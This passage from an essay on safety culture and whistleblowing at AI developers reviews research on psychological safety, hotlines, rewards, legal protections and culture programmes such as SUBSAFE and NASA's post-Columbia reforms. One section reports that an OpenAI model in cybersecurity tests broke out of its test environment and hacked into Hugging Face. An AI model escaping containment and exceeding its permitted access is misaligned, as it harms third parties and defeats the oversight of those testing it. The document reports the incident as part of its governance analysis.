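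Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis described a different danger in *Thick as Thieves* (2011). They gave teams of students an opportunity to cheat, and teams whose members judged actions mainly by their results were more likely to do so, especially when psychological safety was high. Someone who feels free to admit a mistake may also feel free to suggest hiding it from outsiders. Members of a team that scores well on the seven items could therefore discuss a failed test openly with each other and still conceal it from the people who decide on a launch.

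### Silence from fear and silence from futility

People also keep quiet because they expect that reporting a problem will change nothing. Edmondson proposed that team members will reveal an error if they believe that nobody will reject them for it and that the team can make good use of the information. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, lists the perceived safety and perceived efficacy of speaking up as separate factors.

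In Edmondson's data, the second belief added little once she had allowed for the first. It made no difference when team members rated their own learning, and some difference when outside managers rated it. But she asked whether the team was capable, and a boss may still ignore a capable team. In 2010 James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison reported that many employees kept quiet about routine problems because they thought raising them would waste their time, not because they feared the consequences. At Texas City, workers who were surveyed told the consultants they feared a catastrophe, and managers did not act in time, which gave those workers a good reason not to answer another survey.

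Fear and futility need different remedies. If people are afraid to report problems, managers have to change how they respond to bad news, and the company can offer confidential channels and legal protection. If people think reporting is futile, they need to see a manager with enough authority fix a problem, or explain to the person who raised it why it can wait. A confidential channel will not help them, because they would still be telling someone who does nothing.

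A company can test whether fear or a sense of futility keeps people from reporting problems by opening an anonymous channel alongside the ordinary one. If people use it to report problems that nobody raised in person, fear is a likely cause. If it stays empty while auditors keep finding problems, futility is more likely. Edmondson's scale is not enough to tell the two apart, because its items are mostly about how team-mates treat one another and hardly cover whether anyone acts on a report. A team with a high score may still report little because its members don't expect managers to act.

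Staff may also lack the time to report problems. Anita Tucker and Edmondson studied 26 nurses at nine hospitals that had good reputations for nursing. The nurses met nearly one obstacle an hour, such as missing supplies or information. In 93% of cases they worked around the obstacle, for example by borrowing supplies from the next unit, and told nobody who could have stopped it from happening again. They were busy, and regarded coping alone as part of doing the job well. Reassurance and faster responses would not have changed this much unless the nurses also had some spare time in their shifts.

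### Critical thinking and the devil's advocate

Govern 4.1 calls for critical thinking as well as a safety-first mindset, and a team can fail to think critically even when no one is afraid to speak up. The best-known account of this is from the psychologist Irving Janis, who in 1972 used the word groupthink for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. His main example was the group around President Kennedy that approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, so they illustrate his account better than they prove it.

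One of his remedies was to appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the group's preferred plan. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this remedy in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). In some groups one member really disagreed with the majority, and in others a member was assigned to argue the minority position. The real dissenter prompted the others to come up with more and better solutions than the devil's advocate did, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth's team found signs that a devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

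A likely reason is that colleagues do not have to take a devil's advocate seriously, because they know the objections will stop when the meeting ends, whatever they reply. Someone who really disagrees will still disagree the next day and has taken some risk by saying so, which suggests that the objection may be worth considering.

These experiments were short, and the groups had no history or shared career interests. An assigned advocate may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they relied on the expert alone. Assigning the role also protects the person who objects, because everyone knows the boss asked for objections. This may be most useful in teams where psychological safety is too low for anyone to object unasked.

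### Red teams and mandatory challengers

Nemeth's findings apply only partly to red teams, which the Playbook lists as a form of effective challenge. A red-teamer who gets a model to give instructions for making a weapon has produced evidence that anyone can check, so the red-teamer's sincerity does not matter. Sincerity matters more once the argument moves from what a model can do to whether the company should release it, because a challenger then has only arguments to offer, and colleagues can dismiss them as part of the role.

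A company that assigns one person at each launch meeting to object should therefore expect limited results. The others may also stop looking for problems because they think it is that person's job, as lending staff did under the three lines of defence. The company would probably do better to find out who already has doubts. The chair can ask each participant to write down the strongest reason against a launch before the discussion begins, when nobody yet knows what the majority thinks. The chair can then ask anyone with a serious objection to present it, and require a written answer.

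Psychological safety lets people express the doubts they have, but if a company hires people with the same training and the same faith in its product, they may have few. Kroll and colleagues want AI organisations to accept and reward "curmudgeons", by which they mean relentlessly critical thinkers. They list a culture of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster common in information technology. Their advice draws on accident histories, not on a comparison of companies with and without curmudgeons, but it is consistent with Nemeth's experiments. It would be hard to follow in a company that promotes people for being easy to work with.

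### A questionnaire for AI workplaces

In *Measuring AI Leadership*, Akben and Coyne (2026) developed 108 questions about how leaders guide work with AI. Twelve of them concern a psychologically safe climate. Three of the twelve, under the label "Open AI Voice and Dissent", measure whether a leader makes it safe for the team to question what an AI system produces. The other nine cover experimenting with AI, asking for help, and admitting worries over changing roles, with three questions on each.

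In the main test of these questions, 202 leaders recruited online rated themselves, averaging 5.75 out of 7 on voice and dissent. Their answers to the three questions were reasonably consistent with one another and measured something different from existing scales of coaching and team psychological safety. The statistical model for this part of the questionnaire fitted the data only moderately well, and the researchers have not published the wording of the questions.

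Only leaders answered the survey. Their answers can show that they distinguish this kind of openness from other good management, but not that their teams feel able to disagree. A manager who punishes dissent may sincerely believe they welcome it, and in banks, senior staff tended to see the risk climate more favourably than their subordinates did. Akben and Coyne compared the scores with outcomes such as team performance and the management of AI risks, but the same leaders reported those outcomes in the same survey.

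The participants led teams in ordinary workplaces and only had to be familiar with the technology their teams used, so the results are weak evidence about companies that build frontier models. The dissent is also different, because an engineer who says that a model is not ready for release is criticising a decision, often one on which the manager's bonus and reputation depend, while an analyst who tells a manager that a chatbot's sales forecast looks wrong is criticising a tool. At an AI developer, Edmondson's older items, answered anonymously by the engineers, would be more useful, together with a question about what happened the last time somebody objected.

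## What makes it worthwhile for an employee to raise a concern?

Fear and futility both keep people quiet, and a simple comparison shows how they combine. An employee has reason to speak up when

(chance of a change × its value) + expected reward > chance of retaliation × its cost

The value here is what the change is worth to the employee, not to the public. An engineer whose warning stops a dangerous launch may save many strangers from harm, but she gets little of that benefit herself, and if she lost her job, she would bear the whole loss.

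Suppose, in invented units, that fixing a flaw is worth 20 to her and retaliation would cost her 100.

| Situation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers rarely act and sometimes retaliate | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Silence |
| Managers act more often but retaliate as before | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Silence |
| Managers retaliate less but still rarely act | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | Could go either way |
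| Managers act more often and retaliate less | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | Report |

A policy has to change both the chance of retaliation and the chance that managers act on a report. If managers go on ignoring reports, even a tenfold cut in the chance of retaliation only makes the employee indifferent between reporting and staying silent. A reward could cover the 18-unit shortfall in the first row, but if she receives it only when her report succeeds, which happens one time in ten, it has to be worth 180 units.

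Few employees calculate whether raising a concern is worthwhile. Some report out of duty whatever the consequences, and most have to guess the chances from what happened to colleagues. Comparing the expected benefits and harms of reporting is still a useful check on a policy, because a policy that doesn't change the benefits, the harms or their likelihood will probably not change what people do.

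### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

Much of the evidence on what employees lose by raising a concern comes from cases of corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. In their normal work, employees come across evidence that a regulator would have to look for.

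In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% alleged that they lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. Many told reporters that they would not do it again.

The 82% figure covers people who publicly exposed a large fraud, so it does not apply to an engineer who tells her supervisor about a bug. It is based on the whistleblowers' own allegations, and the sample leaves out everyone who foresaw the personal consequences and kept quiet.

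Dyck and colleagues also found signs that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries, and the gap remained after they allowed for other differences between industries. Whistleblowers who won such cases received $46.7 million on average.

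By contrast, the researchers found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave employees of public companies legal protection against retaliation, had any effect on how often employees exposed fraud. Their data ended in 2004, so the law had little time to work, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a ban on retaliation is enough.

### Company hotlines

Sarbanes-Oxley requires public companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report accounting concerns. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 companies, using data from the largest supplier of such systems. Companies that received more reports went on to face fewer government fines and lawsuits, and those they did face cost them less.

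CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. It reports no sign that heavier use led to more complaints to regulators.

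This supports reading a high report count as a sign of openness rather than trouble, as Edmondson did with drug errors. It does not prove that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits. Companies with weaker corporate governance used their hotlines less, so well-run companies may have had both busier hotlines and fewer legal problems.

Only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting, the subject the law was meant to address, while 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. An AI developer that opens a channel for safety concerns should expect a similar mix, and will need someone who can spot a report about a failed safety test among many complaints about managers.

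A company can also have a hotline that doesn't work in practice. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), the Harvard researcher Eugene Soltes sent four inquiries to each of nearly 250 companies, asking what to do about possible accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond promptly.

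Most companies replied, which counts against the view that hotlines are generally for show. But *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that 13% of companies openly discouraged anonymity. Companies with signs of weak internal controls or recent regulatory violations were more likely to do this, and their employees probably need anonymity most.

A company can also reply promptly to a concern without investigating it. Soltes quotes a manager at the security company ADT, which received more than 100 fraud allegations a year on its hotline but did not adequately investigate them before 2014. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to a single theft scheme that cost the company more than $100,000. The manager estimated that acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

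Whether it is worthwhile to raise a concern also depends on how misconduct is punished. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory experiment, tested reporting systems with mild and hesitant penalties for misconduct, which it describes as usual in practice. It warns that a reporting system can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

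### Rewards from the securities regulator

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has paid people between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that fiscal year. The SEC may increase an award if the person also used the company's internal channel, so the programme does not have to draw reports away from employers.

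For an individual, such a reward is uncertain. The SEC issued final denials to 275 people in the same year, so only about one claimant in seven succeeded. Most tips never lead to a claim. The agency received about 27,000 tips, although two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. One whistleblower saved SEC staff considerable time on a case but received nothing because the agency had not collected any money.

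The amounts also vary from year to year. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) puts the 2024 total at $255 million, more than four times the 2025 figure. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of 2026. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August total payouts for the year were slightly up on 2025, but the average award had reached a historic low.

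An AI engineer can collect an SEC award only if the problem involves a breach of securities law, such as her company misleading investors about its safety tests. If she believes a model is dangerous but her company has told investors the truth, she cannot claim an award. Rewards that depend on fines are also a poor fit for successful warnings, because a prevented disaster does not usually lead to a fine.

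### The aviation reporting system

American aviation uses a different kind of reward. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller had cleared them to do and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

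The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA agreed to receive the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what happened, with a name and contact details on a separate strip. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the person with questions. NASA then returns the strip with a date stamp as proof of filing, and keeps no record of the name. The analysts remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If they see a hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

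The FAA may not use a report sent to NASA to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports on with the sender's name attached. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will still waive the fine or suspension for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not show that the person is unqualified, and must be their first in five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

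For an employee deciding whether to report, confidentiality lowers the chance of retaliation, and the waiver is a reward that costs the government almost nothing. NASA has received more than two million reports. The number of reports cannot be used to measure how common a hazard is, partly because people who expect to be caught have the most reason to file. NASA also cannot order anyone to fix the problems reported.

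Governments would find it harder to set up the same system for AI. Pilots feared punishment by the FAA, so the FAA could promise them leniency itself. AI engineers have no government licence to lose, and the punishment they fear would come from their employer. No regulator can commit an employer to leniency without a law. An independent recipient could keep names secret, but if only six people knew about a flaw, their manager could probably guess who reported it.

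### Bonuses, deferral and clawback

Pay can discourage reports even if nobody retaliates. Suppose the engineer in the last row of the table would also receive a bonus worth 20 for launching on time, and a successful report would delay the launch. If she reports, she has a 0.5 chance of losing the bonus, an expected loss of 10. Her total expected loss rises from 2 to 12, more than the 10 she stands to gain, so she again has reason to stay silent. The bonus discourages reports most where managers take them seriously, because a report is most likely to delay the launch there.

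There is good evidence from banks that people respond to such incentives. Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David (2018) studied a large American bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on loan volume. Those officers approved more and larger loans, and their loans were over a quarter more likely to default.

Pay can also encourage caution. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015) asked loan officers from Indian banks to judge real past applications under several pay schemes. Officers who earned money on good loans and lost it on bad ones examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions than those paid for volume. The effect was weaker when the researchers delayed the payment.

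That last result matters because delaying pay is a common way to discourage reckless risk-taking. After the 2008 crisis, regulators in many countries required banks to defer part of senior bonuses for several years, so that the bank could cancel them if the risks went wrong. Many also required clawback, which means recovering bonuses already paid. Deferral matches pay more closely to risk, but if people care less about distant money, it also weakens the incentive.

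Clawback can also come too late. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. Soltes notes that bank officers received numerous hotline reports about this and did not follow them up. After the scandal became public in 2016, the board cancelled or recovered more than $180 million of executives' pay. This may have deterred executives elsewhere, but it did not help the employees who had called the hotline.

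These remedies also need losses that are measurable within a few years. Loans default often enough for a bank to adjust pay accordingly, but an AI developer might take excessive risks for a decade before anything went badly wrong. The developer could more easily reward conduct it can see now, for instance by paying the launch bonus in full when a team delays for a sound safety reason.

Another drawback of deferring pay is that money an employee has not yet received gives the employer leverage over her, and AI developers pay their staff largely in shares.

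### Exit agreements and company policies

In 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article, recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

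That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

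Some companies have since published commitments, which outside groups now score. OpenAI released its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, with a hotline and a promise not to retaliate. That month Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to let staff report breaches of that policy anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that discourages people from raising safety concerns publicly.

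Publishing a company's commitments helps, because employees and journalists can then hold the company to them. But the company itself investigates complaints that it has broken them, and it usually keeps the evidence private. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders have little way to tell who is right.

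### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

The same problem arose on a larger scale that autumn. Over the summer, an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests had broken out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident.

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the hack, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

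The three published a letter on 8 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied leaking to the news site The Information, which had published an article about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's latest model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and might give OpenAI an excuse to restrict outside auditors.

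Each also described the reasons the company had given them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

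OpenAI denies punishing the three fired employees for their views. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says that all three broke its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

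OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment to NPR. The company may have had good grounds. A developer needs to control access to executives' email and details of its models, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss former staff. Managers may also have enforced the rules more strictly against people whose work was embarrassing.

The effect on the remaining staff may not depend on which account is true. An engineer who believes the former employees will think retaliation is more likely. One who believes OpenAI but doesn't know what they did wrong may also avoid outside evaluators, because she can't tell which conversations are safe. The company could reduce this uncertainty by telling staff which rules the three broke and what contact with evaluators it allows.

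### Legal protection in late 2026

The strongest American law written for AI workers is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who used it what they are doing about the report.

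The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who discovers a danger may not be protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee may need legal advice to know whether her concern qualifies, which takes time and money.

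Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief in the danger, and companies could not force them into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

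Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face hack to show the difference. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned a government body beforehand. Congress was still considering the proposal when they wrote in August. The next month, its efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

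According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive obliges organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal channels and protection policies. The directive also protects contractors, former staff, and people who go to the authorities without first telling their employer. An employer that dismisses someone who has made a protected report must prove it had another reason.

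From August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, already had an anonymous reporting tool. But the directive protects only reports of breaches of law, so where the AI Act has no rule on a danger, it leaves the same gap criticised in the 2024 letter. The directive will probably also do little for staff in San Francisco, whose contracts are under American law.

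### What a voluntary framework cannot supply

NIST's Playbook goes further than any of these laws in one respect, because it recommends protecting insiders who report "perceived serious problems" without setting a threshold of deaths or damage. But if a company adopts the framework and still dismisses an employee for such a report, she cannot use the framework to get her job back, recover lost pay or make the company show a court its evidence. In the OpenAI dispute, a court with access to the company's records could compare what the three did with similar breaches by other staff and how managers treated them. Nobody can compel that comparison under a voluntary framework.

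A legal remedy protects an employee less if she is unlikely to win her case. Suppose that a law lets the engineer recover 80 of the 100 units she would lose if she were dismissed in retaliation. With a 50% chance of winning, her expected loss falls to 60, but with a 5% chance it falls only to 96. Richard Moberly (2007) found that in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley, employees who complained of retaliation won only 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% on appeal. This may partly explain why Dyck and colleagues saw no effect from the law.

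A company can make its promise not to retaliate legally binding by writing it into employment contracts. It can also give up its right to force disputes into private arbitration, and agree to keep paying a dismissed employee until an independent person has decided the case. The employee could then sue for breach of contract, even if no whistleblower law covers her concern. NIST could add these terms to the Playbook, but a company that intended to retaliate would be unlikely to adopt them.

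## Can a deliberate programme change an organisation's culture?

Better pay rules and legal protection can make it less risky for an employee to object. Changing what a whole organisation takes for granted is a larger task, and researchers disagree about whether managers can do it deliberately.

Most engineers and management scholars think a deliberate programme can change an organisation's culture. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson writes that top management "sets the culture". If this view is right, an organisation that introduces sound rules, training and leadership should have fewer accidents, and another that copies them should get similar results.

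Sociologists and anthropologists are more sceptical. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) argues that culture emerges from daily dealings between people with different interests and unequal power, so managers cannot reliably engineer it to prevent accidents. Silbey found that the literature promoting safety culture hardly mentions power or conflict. After the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India, a spokesman for American chemical companies pointed to national differences in "safety culture", but eight months later a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) warn that researchers risk losing analytic rigour when they narrow culture to safety alone.

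Kroll and colleagues advise AI developers not to treat culture like an operating system they can install. They accept that team training can improve safety where it helps people overcome hierarchy. But their view implies that a copied programme would work in some organisations and fail in others, depending on who has power and what the organisation rewards, and that it would fade when those conditions change.

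Both views are hard to refute. Silbey notes that when an organisation with all the supposed traits of high reliability has an accident, proponents blame poor management or redefine success. Her own position has a similar weakness, because almost any result fits a culture that nobody can predict. The most informative cases are therefore those in which several organisations tried the same programme.

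### The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators believed that a pipe joint had failed and flooded the engine room. Shipyard workers had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. They found that 14% of those tested were substandard. At that rate more than 400 could have been faulty, but the Navy let the submarine sail.

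Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and get it back to the surface if water gets in. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule but may choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety office checks that both comply. According to Leveson, the requirements prevail even when programme managers complain that meeting them will cause delays.

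The Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning records that someone else can verify, such as a signed weld form or a test result. Work without such a record does not count, however good it was. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, describes the yearly training, in which staff watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

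Sullivan counts 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Leveson lists 15. Both count only one such loss since then, *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Neither treats it as a failure of the programme, because the Navy had not certified *Scorpion*.

Accounts of that loss differ. Leveson writes that the Chief of Naval Operations had allowed a shortened overhaul and deferred the required SUBSAFE inspections to get the submarine back into service sooner. Kroll and colleagues count *Scorpion* as a ship the programme covered and attribute its sinking to the omitted work. Sullivan says SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. Leveson thinks one of the submarine's own torpedoes probably exploded, though Navy acoustics specialists considered an explosion unlikely. The court of inquiry did not determine a cause, according to Naval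 History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)*.

*Scorpion* had no certificate, so its sinking is weak evidence of whether the technical rules work. The deferred inspections are better evidence about the culture, whatever sank the submarine. Within about four years of the *Thresher* disaster, the Navy's most senior officer had set the new requirements aside to save time. Excluding *Scorpion* for lack of a certificate would leave out the case in which the Navy put its schedule ahead of those requirements.

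The average of one loss every three years also makes the improvement look larger than it was. Twelve of the 15 losses on Leveson's list happened before the end of the Second World War. The Navy then lost three submarines in about 18 years before SUBSAFE, and one, *Scorpion*, in the 47 years from the programme's creation to 2010. If the yearly risk had been constant, the chance of at least three of those four losses falling in the first 18 years would be about 7%. Excluding *Scorpion*, the chance of all three losses falling in that period would be about 2%. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how one classifies *Scorpion*.

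Better technology may explain part of the improvement. The Royal Navy, with a smaller fleet, also lost no submarine at sea over those 47 years. SUBSAFE introduced new equipment too, including a better system for surfacing in an emergency. U.S. Naval Institute (2023) says the programme could have prevented the loss of *Thresher*, but nobody can say how much of that protection would have come from the equipment and how much from people's habits.

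### Crew resource management in aviation

Airlines tried to change attitudes more directly. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough. In 1981 United introduced training that became known as crew resource management. It teaches captains to ask for information and junior crew to state concerns clearly and persist with them.

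A 1999 article by the psychologist Robert Helmreich and two colleagues described how the training developed. Early courses were seminars on managerial style, which some pilots dismissed as "charm school". Airlines later had whole crews practise in simulators and wrote the desired behaviour into procedures, such as pre-flight briefings. Most pilots' attitudes improved, but a small minority rejected the training, and the improvement tended to fade even with refresher courses.

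Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training in 2001. Participants generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators, but its effect on accidents was unclear. Airlines became much safer as the training spread, but they also got better engines and new cockpit warning systems. By the late 1990s US regulators required the training at all major airlines, so researchers had no untrained group for comparison.

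Hospitals also borrowed the training, and in 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues compared surgical deaths at 108 American hospitals for military veterans. Deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals whose teams had received the training, and by 7% at the 34 still waiting for it. The study was not randomised, and the programme also introduced briefings before and after operations, so the lower death rate could have come from the new routine as much as from new attitudes.

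### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had hit a wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The official investigators concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA had recently been studying a well-regarded alternative, SUBSAFE. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) describes a team's close examination of it between July and December 2002. The accident followed too soon for the study to have changed much. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that at a hearing in October 2003, the committee's chairman said NASA had only begun to draw up a plan for its organisation.

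In 2004 NASA hired a consultancy, Behavioral Science Technology, for a programme meant to last three years. Its consultants surveyed staff, coached managers in skills such as listening, surveyed staff again within months, and reported progress. The firm was therefore measuring the success of its own programme, mainly by surveying employees who knew that their leaders wanted a better culture.

The evidence from NASA's next steps is more mixed. In July 2005 the first shuttle to fly after the accident shed another large piece of foam, which missed the wing, and NASA grounded the fleet again. Seven members of an independent group that had reviewed the preparations wrote that NASA had not learned some of the lessons it should have.

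Before the following flight, in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally recommended against launching. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight succeeded. The two officials had put their objections on record, which was a real change from 2003, but neither could stop the launch. The Navy's technical authority, by contrast, can refuse to approve a design.

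In July 2013, ten years after the loss of *Columbia*, people at NASA again explained away a warning sign. Water appeared in the astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet, and the team blamed a drink bag without investigating properly. A week later, water leaked into the same helmet during a spacewalk, and he could have drowned. NASA's inquiry found that flight controllers had been reluctant to open a formal investigation because it would take so much work.

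### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Evidence from medicine is better controlled because infections and deaths are common enough to count. In 2004 intensive-care units in Michigan began a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. Doctors followed five steps, including washing their hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Each unit regularly received its own infection figures and took part in a wider programme to improve its safety culture.

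Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the average infection rate across 103 units fell from 7.7 per thousand days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The typical unit had no infections within three months. The team later found that rates had stayed low for three years. But the study had no control group, so infections might have fallen anyway.

Jill Marsteller and colleagues dealt with that problem in a randomised trial published in 2012. It covered 45 intensive-care units in 35 American hospitals, and some hospitals started the programme later than others. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per thousand catheter-days in the early group, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the group still waiting. Once the second group started, its rate fell below 1. The programme evidently worked in those hospitals, although the trial could not separate the effect of a better culture from that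 of better disinfectant.

From 2009, England tried to repeat Michigan's success in a programme called Matching Michigan, which included more than 200 intensive-care units. Groups of units joined in stages so that researchers could see whether infections fell faster after each group's training. The rate in adult units dropped 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48, but Julian Bion and colleagues found that the decline did not speed up after the training. Infections that patients had caught before entering intensive care also fell. English hospitals were already under national pressure to reduce infections, and the researchers concluded that a wider downward trend probably explained most of the improvement.

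Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed and interviewed staff in some of the English units. Many staff saw the programme as imposed by the government, and some distrusted the infection figures. Michigan's hospitals had volunteered, and respected intensive-care specialists led the work. This contrast supports the sceptics' prediction that the same programme will have different effects in different places. A simpler explanation is that England started with a lower infection rate and had already adopted many of the practices, so the programme had less left to improve.

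### The surgical checklist

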